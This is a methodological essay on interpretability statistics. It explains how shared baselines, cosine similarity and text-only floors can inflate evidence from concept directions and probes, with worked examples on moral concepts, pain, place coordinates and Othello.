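### Directions with a shared baseline

To build a profile by direction, researchers often take the mean activation on texts about each concept and subtract the mean activation on one set of neutral texts. Using the same neutral texts for every concept makes even unrelated concepts look similar.

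Let a and b be the mean activations for two concepts and n the mean activation for the neutral texts, all measured from a common center. The two directions are a − n and b − n, and their dot product is

a·b − a·n − b·n + n·n

If a, b and n are unrelated, the first three terms are close to zero, because unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. That leaves the squared length of n. The squared length of each direction is the squared length of its concept mean plus that of n. The cosine is therefore 1/2 if a, b and n are equally long, and 4/5 if n is twice as long as the other two.

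*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) measured this effect for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When the mean of a single baseline set of texts was subtracted, the average cosine between two concepts' directions was about 0.7 to 0.8. Subtracting the mean over all the concepts instead brought the average to zero and made the directions more informative. In one 7B model, the probability that a concept and its direct generalization scored higher than an unrelated pair rose from 0.63 to 0.90.

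This kind of centering requires many concepts because it makes the average cosine between k unrelated directions about −1/(k − 1). This average is negligible for 136 concepts but −0.2 for 6.

A shared baseline matters most when the researcher compares profiles by cosine similarity. Suppose the entries in each model's table average 0.5 and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other model's entries. The cosine between the two tables is then 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96, although their correlation is zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows the same weakness in matching neurons with concepts. Adding a constant of 1 to the neurons' activations left cosine similarity almost unable to identify the right concepts, but did not affect measures such as Pearson correlation.

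Correlation removes a uniform offset, but not every effect of the baseline. Suppose all the concepts are unrelated, half of the concept means are as long as n, and the other half are twice as long. The cosine between two directions is then 0.5 if both concepts have shorter means, 0.32 if only one does, and 0.2 if neither does. If the same concepts have the longer means in both models, the two tables correlate perfectly. This might happen simply because the concepts with the most distinctive vocabulary have longer means.

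### Calibrating the cosines

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes a useful test of how informative such cosines are. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into six kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each kind, the study trained a probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones, each matched to its moral counterpart in length, syntax and topic. It used the probes' weights as the directions. The table gives average cosines for a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

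| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | Matched to each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic | Matched to each sentence | 0.01 |
| Six unrelated concepts | One shared set of 40 | 0.53 |

The unrelated concepts come out almost exactly as expected, near zero with matched neutral sentences and near 0.5 with a shared set. An average of 0.26 is therefore good evidence that the moral directions have something in common if they were computed with matched sentences, but it would be unremarkable if they used a shared set.

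It is less clear what that is. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the test doesn't separate moral content from emotional charge. The unrelated concepts are also a mixture of grammar, style and subject matter, whereas the six moral foundations are all the same kind of concept, and six concepts of another kind, such as sports, might share a direction too.

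The size of the cosines also depends on how the researcher computes the directions. In the first layer, the average cosine was 0.41 for differences between mean activations and 0.22 for probe weights. Reblitz-Richardson found similar averages in a 7B model and in one with a different architecture, so the moral directions overlap to about the same extent in all three models. But two models can have the same average even if entirely different pairs of foundations are close together in each.

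### Pain and fear

The choice of baseline can change whether two concepts seem related. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked in 25 language models for a direction that represents pain specifically. They took the mean activation on sentences about painful situations and subtracted the mean on five kinds of control sentences, including ones about fear and ones about other negative emotions. For the fear direction, they subtracted the mean on neutral sentences.

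| Baseline | Cosine of pain with fear | Cosine of pain with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All controls for pain, neutral sentences for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| All controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Subtracting controls that include fear makes the pain direction less similar to the fear direction, while subtracting the same neutral sentences from both makes them more similar. Tagliabue and colleagues note this dependence on the choice of controls. They conclude that pain shares a large component with fear and negative emotion, and that what remains after removing that component is distinct and consistent across models.

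The consistency across models is weaker evidence than it appears, because every model was tested with the same procedure and the same sentences. Barenholtz found the same pattern in all three static-embedding baselines. The cosines with fear and negative emotion therefore don't show that the 25 models share a representation of pain beyond what the words provide.

Other parts of the profile distinguish the language models from static embeddings. Tagliabue and colleagues built a second pain direction from sentences that follow a rigid template. Its cosine with the first was 0.61 in the language models, but only 0.14 to 0.30 in four sets of static embeddings. The pain direction's cosine with sadness was 0.38 in the language models, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 in Barenholtz's static embeddings. These two similarities are better candidates for something language models have in common, since the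 vocabulary alone doesn't reproduce them.

### Shared texts and shared speakers

Directions can also look similar because they were built from the same items. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. When the researchers built every direction from all ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions' directions came from the shared voices. They removed this part by building one direction from half of the speakers and the other from the rest.

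Splitting the speakers into two halves also shows how high the cosine between two emotions could be. The anger directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise, which is nearly as high as it would be if anger and surprise were the same emotion. For sadness, by contrast, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than its highest cosine with any other emotion.

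When two models read the same texts, the texts' vocabulary makes their tables similar. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares tables of distances between 160 texts in five models. Before the first layer, the average rank correlation between two models' tables was already 0.90 for one set of texts and 0.93 for another. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network and was about 0.65 at the end. Shuffling the texts gave correlations close to zero at every depth, so a permutation test would have made the agreement before the first layer look like the strongest result. A table of directions built from such texts can have the same problem.

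Gangloff's results suggest that vocabulary can account for much of what these directions capture. A text about one mathematical structure, such as rings, scores lower on another structure's direction the farther apart the two structures are in a graph of definitions. But this relationship disappeared after Gangloff regressed out the same scores computed from word frequencies.

A profile of concept directions can miss information specific to the language model, even when the model's activations contain it. In a 32B model, a probe for whether statements such as "x is a group" are true distinguished true statements from near misses almost perfectly on structures absent from its training. The same kind of probe failed when given word counts instead of activations.

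### Weighting the cosine by covariance

An ordinary cosine gives every dimension of activation space equal weight, including the thousands in which the activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a weighted version, called the Mahalanobis cosine. For probe weights u and v, it is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test items. Two probes that rank the items in nearly the same way can have a low ordinary cosine if their weights differ in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

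Ying and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to ethics, and tested how well each probe worked on the other kinds. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in this transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the probes' weights could differ in many irrelevant ways.

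The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because each probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly on its own kind of statement. Any other probe whose outputs correlate with it on those statements must also separate them well. Still, the comparison shows that a low ordinary cosine similarity is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

As with CKA, a single high-variance direction can dominate a covariance-weighted score. Two probes with weights (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.01. If the first dimension has a variance of 1,000 and the other two have a variance of 1, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is 10 / 11 = 0.91. Researchers should check for outlier dimensions before using the Mahalanobis cosine, and it makes sense to report both cosines.

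To compare two models, a researcher can compute a table of Mahalanobis cosines within each model and correlate the two tables. Unlike ordinary cosines, Mahalanobis cosines don't change if someone stretches a model's axes and adjusts the probe weights to compensate.

### Linguistic signatures of 43 models

Profiles can nevertheless show which properties of sentences make models similar or different, which a single similarity score can't. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) used them for this in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*. They compared 43 models from 10 families, including transformers and two alternatives to them, recurrent networks and state-space models.

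The inputs were about 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses, described by 12 features such as tense and the type of clause. The sentences were balanced so that the features were nearly independent of one another. For every layer, Jalouzot and colleagues took these steps:

1. Measure the distance between the activations of every two sentences at the final token.
2. Fit a weighted combination of feature differences, including interactions between features, whose order best matches the order of those distances.
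3. Shuffle one feature's differences on held-out sentences, and record how much the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances falls.

The drops for all the features make up the layer's linguistic signature. Unlike in an ordinary probe profile, a feature that a probe can easily decode gets a low value if it has little effect on the distances between sentences. The values are also all on the same scale, because each is a difference between rank correlations.

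To compare models with different numbers of layers, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to find the best match between them. They then tested which model properties predicted the distances between signatures. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by model family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers were weaker predictors, and architecture type contributed little.

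This design avoids much of the trouble with default similarity. A pattern common to all 43 models makes every pair look more alike, but it doesn't explain why some pairs are closer than others. The signatures also show the source of a difference. Layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B resembles layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a state-space model, more than layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, although Pythia is closer to Qwen in size and architecture. The type of relative clause strongly affects distances in the Pythia and Mamba layers, but not in the Qwen layer.

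However, the comparison is weak in the first and last layers. In many families, the signatures of the last layers become similar again to those of the first. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that models have to return to a representation of words to predict the next one. But the feature differences predict distances poorly in the first and last layers, with rank correlations of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle. When the fit is that poor, all the values in a signature are likely to be small, and two signatures with only small values are close together whatever the layers represent.

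Jalouzot and colleagues also left out Pythia-2.8B, partly because its signatures were inconsistent with those of neighboring Pythia models. They suspected a faulty copy of the model and may well be right, but excluding a model because it differs from other models in its family makes the family look more uniform. They note that their results depend on the chosen features and on artificial sentences with a narrow range of structures.

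### Testing a profile similarity

A researcher who wants to use profile similarity as evidence can do the following:

1. **Remove the common pattern.** Subtract the profile of static embeddings, or of the average model, from each profile.
2. **Compare ranks.** Compute the rank correlation of what remains, with and without the most extreme target.
3. **Resample targets.** Draw the targets with replacement a few thousand times to get an interval for the correlation.
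4. **Use matched random targets.** Repeat the whole comparison with made-up properties that resemble the real ones statistically.

The subtraction in step 1 can create similarity for the same reason that a shared neutral set can. If GloVe's profile has as much noise as the models' profiles, subtracting it from both gives an expected correlation of 0.5 between unrelated models. Using GloVe for one model and Word2Vec for the other reduces the problem if their noise is independent. Subtracting the average profile of 20 other models also works, because it lowers the expected correlation to about 0.05. If the average included only the two models being compared, the remainders would always correlate at −1.

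Subtraction also leaves part of the common pattern in place if the language models follow it more strongly than static embeddings do. In Barenholtz's data, subtracting GloVe's profile from Pythia's and Word2Vec's from Llama-2's leaves two remainders that rank the six targets in the same order. Both language models gain most over static embeddings on the targets where static embeddings already score highest. Regressing each profile on a static one, instead of subtracting it, allows for such proportional gains, but doing so reliably takes many more than six targets.

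Resampling layers in step 3 would make the interval far too narrow, because neighboring layers are nearly identical. Resampling pairs of concepts would have the same effect. Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 concept directions produce 536,130 cosines per model, but all the cosines that involve one concept depend on the same texts. Gangloff therefore resamples whole concepts and recomputes the statistic on all the pairs between them. Closely related targets, such as latitude and longitude, should also be resampled together.

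The random properties in step 4 should match the real ones in sample size, distribution of values and variation between countries. One way to make them is to swap countries' average values at random, then shuffle the places' deviations from the average within each country. The researcher trains probes in both models for one random counterpart of each real property, correlates the two profiles, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the real profiles are no more similar than the random ones, the similarity reflects how the values are distributed over places and countries, and the models need not share anything specific to latitude or population.

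For profiles by direction, researchers can use random groups of texts instead of random properties. They build a direction from each group using the same baseline as for the real concepts, so the random tables include any similarity the baseline creates.

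## Setting a floor from the text alone

A place's name often indicates roughly where it is, so a probe can predict coordinates even if the model has no map. In Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, for example, the United Kingdom has many more railway stations than any other country, and a probe could learn to place every name containing "railway station" there. To interpret a probe's score, a researcher needs a floor, which is the held-out score that can be reached using only simple information about the input.

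Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. Their linear probes on Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of 39,585 places, and 0.79 to 0.84 for the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. Larger models scored higher. Neural-network probes improved the place scores by at most 0.02, which suggests that the relationship is close to linear. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

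They did not run these probes on static embeddings, although earlier work gave a reason to. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. A linear probe on Word2Vec reduced the average error by 50% compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 36% for GPT-2 and 56% for the larger of two BERT models. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models hold limited geographic information, and not much more than Word2Vec.

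Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to the size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. They were right that bigger models would do better, but nobody knew until 2026 how well word vectors would do on Gurnee and Tegmark's own, much larger dataset.

### Word vectors on the same places

Barenholtz reran the analysis with each name represented by the average of its words' static vectors, keeping the same ridge probes, train-test split and scoring. The vectors came from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, each with 300 numbers per word. The analysis excludes the 8% to 15% of place names in which no word has a vector.

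| R² on held-out items | Place coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Word vectors explain half or more of the variance in place coordinates, so an R² of 0.5 from a language model would not be evidence of a map. Llama-2 scores far higher, and Barenholtz ruled out two uninteresting explanations. When Barenholtz compressed the activations to 300 principal components, Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, so the higher scores are not explained by the probe having 4,096 or more numbers to use. Averaging the input embeddings of the word pieces in each name gave only 0.53 and 0.60, so most of the gain arises in the layers that follow.

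Barenholtz also looked for words whose GloVe vectors are close to those of places farther east or west. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to "ucla" and "purdue". Similarity to some of these words correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although none of the words refers to a coordinate. Country names matter more than most words. Removing the 20 dimensions they span lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched random words, but most of the signal remained.

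### Vectors for entities

An average of word vectors can't show which place a name refers to. The average for Dallas County, Iowa, includes the vector for "Dallas", which mostly reflects the city in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. That vector is trained to predict both the words around links to the article and the other articles connected to it by links. The scores below are for the 89% of places that have one of these vectors.

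| | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. On year of death, they score 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's 0.82.

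The entity vectors match Pythia's activations on R², but Pythia's typical error is half as large. Because R² depends on squared errors, the two can tie only if Pythia makes some very large errors, such as putting a place on the wrong continent. For most places, Pythia's activations give a much better location than the entity vectors do. Llama-2-7B's median error is less than a third of that of the entity vectors.

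The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already matched to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out from the name which place is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Articles about towns tend to link to neighboring towns and the surrounding region, so the vectors' training data is rather like a list of which places are near each other. Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof. It shows that a probe can reach 0.79 without processing context, but not that Pythia reaches its score in the same way.

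### How much comes from the country

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a probe might only be using the country. To measure how well the country alone predicts coordinates, Barenholtz built a group oracle, a predictor that receives the true country of each test place and returns the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores. A predictor can therefore reach an R² of 0.88 on this dataset without any information about where places lie within their countries.

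Barenholtz then subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what remained. The oracle scores zero on this measure. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. Barenholtz concludes from this and similar results for centuries that the language models' advantage is mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, and that they order places and people poorly within those groups.

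But a low correlation within countries is also what one would expect from a real map that is blurred. If a probe's typical error is 758 km, it can't order the towns of a small country well, whatever the activations contain. A rough calculation shows how much ordering a blurred map would give. Suppose that each prediction is the true latitude plus an error that has nothing to do with location, possibly rescaled. If W is the share of the variance that lies within countries, the expected correlation within countries is

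r = √(W / (W + 1/R² − 1))

For latitude, W is 0.04. With Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.88, r is √(0.04 / 0.176), or 0.48. The table compares such estimates with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Target and representation | R² | Measured r within groups | Expected r from an evenly blurred map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, GloVe | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Latitude, Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Latitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
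| Longitude, GloVe | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Longitude, Pythia-2.8B | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Longitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Year of death, GloVe | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Year of death, Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year of death, Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For year of death, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would produce, so the poor ordering within centuries is no evidence that the models store only the century. A century is a rounded year, so any gain in accuracy will look like better sorting into centuries until the errors are well below 100 years.

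For places, by contrast, all the representations order locations within countries less accurately than an evenly blurred map would, so country membership seems to contribute something of its own. Llama-2-7B still comes much closer to the blurred map than GloVe does, with between half and three quarters of the correlation expected from that map.

### Removing the country

Barenholtz also removed country information directly from the activations by fitting a linear map from country labels to activations, subtracting its predictions, and training a new probe on the remainder. For both language models, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

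The R² would have been low almost regardless of how well the probe mapped each country. With differences between countries removed, only 4% of the variance in latitude is left to explain, so even a perfect map of every country would score just 0.04. The correlation within countries is more informative, and for Llama-2-7B it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Separating the countries from one another probably made the original probe less accurate within them. A correlation of 0.55 means the new probe can explain about 30% of the variance within countries, and 30% of 4% is 0.012, which agrees with the R² Barenholtz reports.

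Static vectors account for a fairly small part of this ordering. When Barenholtz also removed everything that the static vectors predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So Llama-2-7B's activations contain geographic detail within countries that these word vectors lack, at least in linear form. That detail could still come from groupings smaller than countries. About a quarter of the names in the raw data included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe could get much of the ordering from those.

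A probe trained within a single country avoids the problem of the country label. Gurnee and Tegmark trained one on about 30,000 places in the United States, where Llama-2-7B scored 0.80. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, far higher than the 0.35 and 0.23 from the probe trained on the whole world. Barenholtz did not analyze these places.

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, did the same for France with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each probe on 100 of the country's 1,000 largest municipalities and tested it on the other 900. Among the Qwen models up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones tended to give smaller errors. But Decoupes and Guille report no scores for word vectors or spelling, and many French place names contain clues to their location. Names that start with "Plou"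 are typical of Brittany, and names that end in "ac" are typical of the southwest. Without a floor, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from such clues.

### Could word statistics contain a map?

A model could acquire a map by learning from word associations, so the two may not be alternatives, although people often read the comparison with static vectors as a choice between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a map could arise this way.

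Suppose that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the things they refer to. Two months would then appear together more often the closer they are in the year, and two cities more often the closer they are on the globe. Karkada and colleagues prove that the components of word embeddings trained on such text vary in waves with position, slowly for the components with the most variance and faster for later ones. A linear probe can combine these components to recover the coordinate, and each additional component makes the result more precise.

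The structure doesn't require the words to occur together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentions two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. The use of many other words varies with the season, and each month's pattern of association with those words is enough to determine its position on the circle.

If this account is right for geography, word vectors may contain a rough map too, so their success isn't evidence against a map in language models. Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a map from word associations, not that language models lack a map. But the theory's central assumption is doubtful for places. If only distance mattered, GloVe's ordering within countries (0.06) should be closer to a blurred map's (0.19). Borders probably matter as well, because places in one country share vocabulary. The blurred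 timeline does fit GloVe well for years, where the theory has detailed empirical support.

### What the activations add

Subtracting the floor from a probe's score can hide what a model contributes, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing*. Suppose a model's activations encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". A probe on them would score lower than a probe on static word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. Subtraction would give a negative number, even though the activations contain exactly the information the word vectors lack.

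Conditional probing avoids this by giving the second probe both sources:

gain = score(floor features and activations together) − score(floor features alone)

The conditional gain measures what the activations add to the word vectors, without penalizing them for what they leave out. For part of speech in ELMo, subtraction gives 0.20 bits of usable information in the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 in the second, while the conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent decline between the layers came from losing information that the word vectors already contain. In RoBERTa, subtraction also suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but the conditional gain stays high much deeper into the network. The two methods agree for named entities and sentiment.

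For place coordinates, the conditional gain over GloVe also matches the difference between the separate scores, at about 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude. Appending static vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contain nearly all the linearly decodable information about location that the vectors do.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.3 is large if the most anyone could gain is 0.4, and small if it is 0.9. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore adds a ceiling, the best score that the model's full input makes possible. The distance from the floor to the ceiling is the headroom, and the normalized score is the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

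score = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the world's places, Garg computed a floor from spelling. The features were the counts of all sequences of two to four characters in each name, and the best of several decoders, fitted to the same training places, reached an R² of 0.61. With a ceiling of 1, Llama-2-70B's score is

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine several studies of the same effect. Each study comes with an estimate and its sampling variance, and the model has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both the sampling variances and the differences between true effects. When sampling noise dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which made the representation look worse.

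In this artificial task, Garg could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalized score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the model's activations still held about the same share of the available information. The conditional gain alone would have been misleading, because it fell by nearly half, from 0.58 to 0.31.

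Garg then applied the method to four published claims about language models. The table gives R² for places and years, and accuracy for the rest. Ranges in the table run from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
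| Year of death | 0.60 | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Othello board, black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine or theirs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | Too little headroom |

**Geography.** The world and US results can be distinguished from a floor based on spelling, but the New York result can't. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, because Llama-2-70B's advantage over smaller models was largest in New York. Its score there, 0.36, is within the margin of error of the floor. Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and larger models may simply make better use of those.

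The spelling floor is also slightly higher than the averaged word vectors' scores for both places and years. The comparison isn't exact, since Garg allowed nonlinear decoders and included every name. Still, it suggests that some of the word vectors' success has little to do with associations learned from a corpus. A probe can use the vector for "County" just as a label and learn where counties are from the places in the training set. Running the same probe with a random vector for each word would test this.

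Researchers trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then probed it for the state of the board. Discs change color when the opponent surrounds them. Garg's floor is computed from who placed each disc and when, without tracking the color changes. It reaches 80% accuracy, which is more than a linear probe achieves when the labels are black, white and empty. When the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe reaches 99%. The probe results are therefore strong evidence that the model represents the board, but only with the relative labels.

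Other work found directions in activations that separate true statements from false ones. In two datasets that compare numbers, the wording alone gives the answer 97% to 99% of the time, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on either is weak evidence that the model represents truth. Testing on statements about Spanish translations lowers the floor, because a text classifier trained on the number datasets is at chance there, while the probes are still 97% accurate.

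Probes on a chat version of Llama-2 predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words reached 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and a chat version of Llama-2 wrote these conversations under instructions to play users with a given attribute, so the text contains the answers by design. The probes might still reflect a real model of the user, but this dataset can't show that they do.

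### When the normalized score does not apply

The formula gives misleading scores when the floor is far below chance. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cues reverse. The floor is then 0, so with a ceiling of 1, a probe that guesses at random would score 0.5. Garg reports the raw accuracies in such cases.

Very small headroom makes the score unstable. A probe for the user's education that was about four points less accurate than the floor got a normalized score of −1.17. Comparing the probe's accuracy directly with the floor is better.

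The ceiling is usually unknown for language models. Predicting where a town is requires knowledge that the training places can't supply, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive score. Estimating the ceiling too low would inflate the score. The spelling floor is also uncertain. Character sequences identify most names almost completely, and with unlimited training data they would be as informative as the names themselves. The floor therefore measures how much a decoder can learn from some 30,000 labeled names. The decoder has to be trained on the same items as the probe, and a better decoder might raise the floor.

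Finally, the score can understate what a model adds if the activations have lost some of the information in the floor. Using the conditional gain in the numerator corrects this. Garg proves that, with ideal predictors, the resulting score is never lower than the ordinary one.

### Which floors to use

No single floor suits every claim, and the choice of floor can change the conclusion. A nonlinear probe for the black-or-white Othello board recovers 72% of the headroom above a floor that uses only the move number and the square's position, but 45% of the headroom above one that includes who placed each disc. Garg recommends choosing a series of floors, each containing more information than the last, before looking at the probe's scores.

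Six floors are worth trying for place coordinates. Applying Garg's formula to Barenholtz's results shows how Llama-2-7B's normalized score depends on the choice of floor.

| Floor | Floor's R² | Llama-2-7B's normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features, here spelling | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 2. Static word vectors | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| 3. Entity vectors, on the places they cover | 0.79 | 0.50 |
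| 4. The model's own input embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 5. Country labels | 0.96 to 0.97 | About 0.3, from the conditional gain |
| 6. The same model, untrained | – | – |

Surface features come first because they need nothing except the inputs. For sentences, they should include word counts and length.

Static word vectors add associations between words, so a probe can use words that never appear in its training items. This matters when researchers try to rule out simple cues by banning a word. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about a character with a certain emotion without naming the emotion. Using averaged word vectors on 12 emotions from a replication of that experiment, Barenholtz assigned 41% to 51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. As with the pain direction, the surrounding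 vocabulary still reveals much of what the banned word would have.

Entity vectors are the most demanding floor built from word associations, but they exist only for things with a Wikipedia article. Every representation does worse on places without an article. Llama-2-7B's R² for longitude is 0.90 on places with an entity vector and 0.71 on the others, so it is essential to score the floor and the model on the same items.

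The model's input embeddings contain the information available before the first layer. The floor should use the embeddings of every token in the name. The last token's embedding represents only the final piece of most names, so using it alone makes the floor too low.

Country labels need the conditional gain, because the activations identify the country imperfectly and the ordinary score would be far below zero. The 0.3 in the table is estimated from the correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 that remained after Barenholtz removed the country. It is the lowest figure and the most relevant to a claim about a detailed map.

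An untrained model sets a floor for probes, as it does for CKA. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on such randomized networks and testing whether the trained model's result is distinguishable from theirs.

The floor also depends on which weights are random. A fully randomized network can pass on only which tokens a name contains and in what order, so for place names its floor is close to the one from spelling. Keeping the trained input embeddings and randomizing only the later layers gives a stricter test, because any score above that floor must come from what the later layers have learned.

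## Testing whether a model encodes this particular map

A probe on Llama-2's activations locates places far better than a probe on spelling or averaged word vectors, so the activations contain location information that those baselines lack. But probes can read many different maps from the same activations, so a good score for latitude and longitude doesn't show which map, if any, the model uses to arrange places.

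If a linear probe recovers latitude and longitude exactly, adding its latitude weights to its longitude weights gives a probe for their sum, which increases toward the northeast. Other combinations of the weights give a map stretched to twice its north–south length, or one in which every meridian leans east. Linear probes can recover all these rotated, stretched and sheared maps exactly, so the original probe's success is no evidence that north–south is a special direction for the model.

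A probe may also read properties that aren't combinations of latitude and longitude. If nearby places have similar activations, a probe can often recover any property that changes gradually from place to place, such as average temperature. The waves in Karkada and colleagues' theory would allow this, since a sum of enough waves approximates any smooth function of position. Their bound on the squared error for the coordinates of a two-dimensional map halves when the number of components quadruples. They found that the largest components in word embeddings, text embeddings and language models vary slowly across the 48 contiguous US states, much as they would if only the distance between two states determined how often their names occur together.

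### Decoding from random features

A map can even be readable from features that no training has shaped. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, base this argument on a classic result about random nonlinear functions of an input. A target that varies smoothly enough with the input equals a weighted average over all such functions. A linear probe on a random sample of them can approximate that average, and the more functions it has, the smaller the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, suitable probe weights exist if the number of features is at least

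kK²R² / (εδ)

Here k is the number of coordinates, K is the largest value a feature can take, R measures how rough the target is, and ε is the squared error allowed. For two coordinates with K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,200 features, which is fewer than the 4,096 in an activation of the smallest Llama-2.

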